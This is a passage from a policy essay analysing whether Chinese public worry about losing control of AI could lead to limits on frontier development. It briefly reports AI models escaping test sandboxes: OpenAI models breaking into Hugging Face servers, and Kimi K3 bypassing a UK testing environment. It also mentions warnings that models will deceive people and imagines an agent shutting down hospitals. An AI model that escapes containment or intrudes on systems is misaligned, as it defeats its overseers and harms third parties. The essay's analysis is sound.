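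The strongest language so far came from Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026), Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November.

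That warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on international cooperation. Qing also discusses deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing calls for safety "red lines" without saying where they should be, doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and wants industry to have room to experiment. The essay suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

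Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Qiushi essay appeared. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved whenever armed forces use AI to make decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the Chinese government published only a brief account of the talks, with few details. jacquesthibs also quotes Sheehan's view that the essay used the strongest language on existential risk yet seen in such an authoritative outlet, but cautions in the post that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

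### Experts, leaders and foreigners, but no visible public pressure

None of these documents is known to have followed a public outcry about losing control of AI. Sheehan's contacts told him that the robotaxi dispute in Wuhan had changed officials' minds about jobs, but nobody seems to have published a similar account about catastrophic risk. The Qiushi essay doesn't mention Chinese public opinion. Officials may have read confidential reports on public fears, but their interest in catastrophic risk has simpler explanations.

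The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese AI figures later took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Carnegie thinks this made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though a lower one than economic growth.

Some of these scientists, including Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, now help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, quotes Yao as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could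 cause human extinction. MIRI has an interest in finding Chinese allies, but both men are well known and gave these warnings publicly.

Foreign accidents matter too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see how well the models could attack software, but had not given them direct internet access. The models got online anyway, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers.

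Qiushi's website responded within days with *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026). The commentary cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of completely losing control. It mentioned sceptics but said more and more people saw the risk as real. It called for faster governance but rejected giving up AI. The only public reaction it mentioned came from American internet users, who compared the break-out to the film *The Terminator*.

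Officials' fear of future unrest could also count as public influence, but they have little reason to expect protests demanding better control of superintelligence. Most likely, the warnings about catastrophic risk came from Chinese experts and foreign events, and the leadership decided how seriously to take them.

### How loss of control compares with other worries

The disputes over GM rice, nuclear fuel plants and zero-COVID suggested five conditions that might make the government more likely to give way. The table applies them to four worries about AI. The fourth row covers whether anyone inside the state has a reason to side with the public.

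| Condition | Deepfake fraud | Harm to minors from AI companions | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes, though the best-known case is American | Yes | Not yet in China |
| Collective action | Unlikely | Possible among parents | Likely | Very unlikely |
| Who gets the blame | Criminals | AI companies | Employers and technology companies | American AI companies, so far |
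| Support inside the state | Strong | Strong | Divided | Strong for monitoring, little sign of any for limits |
| Cost of yielding | Low | Low | High, but lower for a few industries | Low for monitoring, very high for limits |
| Policy so far | Rules on labels and consent | Ban on virtual partners for minors | Some caution and mostly voluntary protections | Frameworks, plans and guidelines for agents |

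Victims of deepfake fraud lose money and can say how much. They are scattered, so they are unlikely to protest together, but the government has reasons to act even if they don't. Victims blame criminals, whom no ministry wants to defend, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already wants to know who made a piece of content. Labels on AI-generated content cost companies little and can help victims while increasing the government's control, though they won't stop a criminal who removes them.

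The suicide of an American teenager attached to a chatbot made it easy for Chinese specialists and parents to picture how chatbots could harm minors. Parents know one another through schools and could organise, though there is no sign that they have. They can also blame companies for the harm. The government had already restricted children's gaming, and banning virtual partners for minors took a product away from some companies without affecting the rest of the industry.

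Public fear of AI layoffs meets most of the conditions for influencing policy, but stopping automation would require the government to give up a central economic goal. Support within the state is divided because some officials are responsible for both protecting jobs and expanding the use of AI.

Nobody in China is known to have suffered from an AI system escaping human control, and the people who worry about it don't share a workplace or neighbourhood. For now, state media can blame American companies. A Chinese system could also cause harm, which would make this harder. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed a testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Many officials support monitoring and emergency planning, which cost little. No ministry is known to want a limit on how powerful Chinese AI may become, and such a limit could cause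 China to lose its position in the race with the United States.

These entries are judgements, and the conditions come from only three disputes. The policies on the first three worries were also known before the table applied the conditions to them, so their fit with the conditions is not a test of those conditions. The last column is the most useful because it separates monitoring from limits, two demands that people easily confuse. The government is already doing some of the monitoring a worried citizen might want, without much public pressure, but even strong pressure might not bring about limits.

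### What could give public worry more influence?

If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its control and shut down a city's hospitals, AI risk would then have victims in China, whose families would share a grievance and have a company to blame. An accident this serious would be a focusing event in Shaoguang Wang's sense, like the death of Sun Zhigang in 2003.

The Chinese public might be ready to react to an AI accident. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked whether machines must never decide life and death without human control. Chinese respondents averaged 5.49 on a scale where 7 meant strong agreement. People could invoke this principle after an accident, although they may not hold it very firmly. The Chinese sample also leaned towards finding it appropriate for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units without human intervention (an average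 of 4.98 out of 7).

Limiting dangerous AI also fits the Party's own goals much better than most public demands do. Citizens who wanted AI to stay under control would be repeating Xi, so officials could agree with them without admitting that a policy was wrong. The security services are already concerned. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

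Officials would also have allies and existing proposals to draw on, including proposals from political advisers such as Qi Xiangdong and Miao Wei. In *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), an interview published by China Daily, Zeng Yi told a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first with superintelligence. After an AI accident, safety researchers could play the role that sociologists played for delivery riders.

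An agreement with the United States would help as well, because China would give up less if its rival accepted the same limits. In the 2024 student survey, 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. People who would oppose a slowdown by China alone might therefore support a joint one.

### Why it might still change little

Loss of control is hard to campaign against, since even specialists in China disagree about what it means. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition in Chinese writing and says the term generally just means the opposite of control. People who ask the government to prevent loss of control can't easily tell whether a new framework has done so, whereas workers who ask for severance pay know whether they have received it.

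A public campaign would also have nobody to lead it. Most of the people who understand the danger best work for AI companies or the state, and they can lose their access if they speak too freely. The people who would suffer most from a catastrophe can't lead a campaign either, because they don't know in advance who they are.

Rivalry with the United States is probably the biggest obstacle. In the CISS survey, strategic competition with the United States ranked as the top threat. About 60% of respondents rated it high or very high, twice as many as for uncontrolled AI, which ranked 13th. The American technology blockade ranked third. A leader who slowed Chinese AI to reduce the danger of uncontrolled AI might therefore seem to be worsening two of the top three threats.

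Statements by American politicians strengthen this argument. In September 2026 Trump played down the need to check AI development, saying he worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Chinese officials have little reason to assume that the United States would pause if China did.

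Rivalry also makes it risky for a Chinese citizen to ask for a slowdown. The Global Times, which had reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings, attacked the company's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. A CISS commentary argues that American talk of "existential risks" presents US technology giants as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Opponents of GM food could sound patriotic, whereas critics can accuse people who want to slow AI of helping a foreign plot. Worrying about American models is safer, but it leads to spending on cyber defence and more support for Chinese models.

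Finally, the state would probably suppress anything that looked like a movement, just as censors deleted posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government also backed. Even if a group demanding safer AI agreed with Xi about human control, it might be unable to march or collect signatures in public. It would have to depend on scattered comments and experts, which allows slow, cautious influence but rules out most of the pressure that worked in Heshan or against zero-COVID.

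Public worry about catastrophic AI risk probably wouldn't lead China to limit frontier development. There is a fairly convincing case that it could lead to smaller measures, such as compulsory accident reporting or outside testing of powerful models. These would annoy companies but wouldn't require China to stop competing in frontier AI.

### Would worry bring censorship or limits on AI?

Chinese authorities would almost certainly try to control speech first, because that is faster and easier than changing policy. State media were already trying to calm anxiety about AI in early 2026, and censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes that had attracted wide attention online.

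The articles from September 2026 show that Chinese media can still discuss human extinction quite openly, at least when the frightening systems are American. Censors would probably be much stricter about an accident at a Chinese laboratory, especially if people started asking which officials had approved its work.

Censorship wouldn't rule out a policy change. After the Fukushima accident, censors deleted rumours about radiation while the State Council stopped approving new reactors. After an AI accident, leaders might likewise impose the first restrictions for their own reasons, and public worry could then make them harder to lift.

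Those restrictions would probably start with services the public uses, because the CAC already has power over them. It could stop approving new chatbots, for example, but the 2023 rules don't cover models a company uses only internally. To stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model for its own use, the government would need to use other powers or create new ones. Ordinary people would also find it hard to demand this, since they might not know the model existed.
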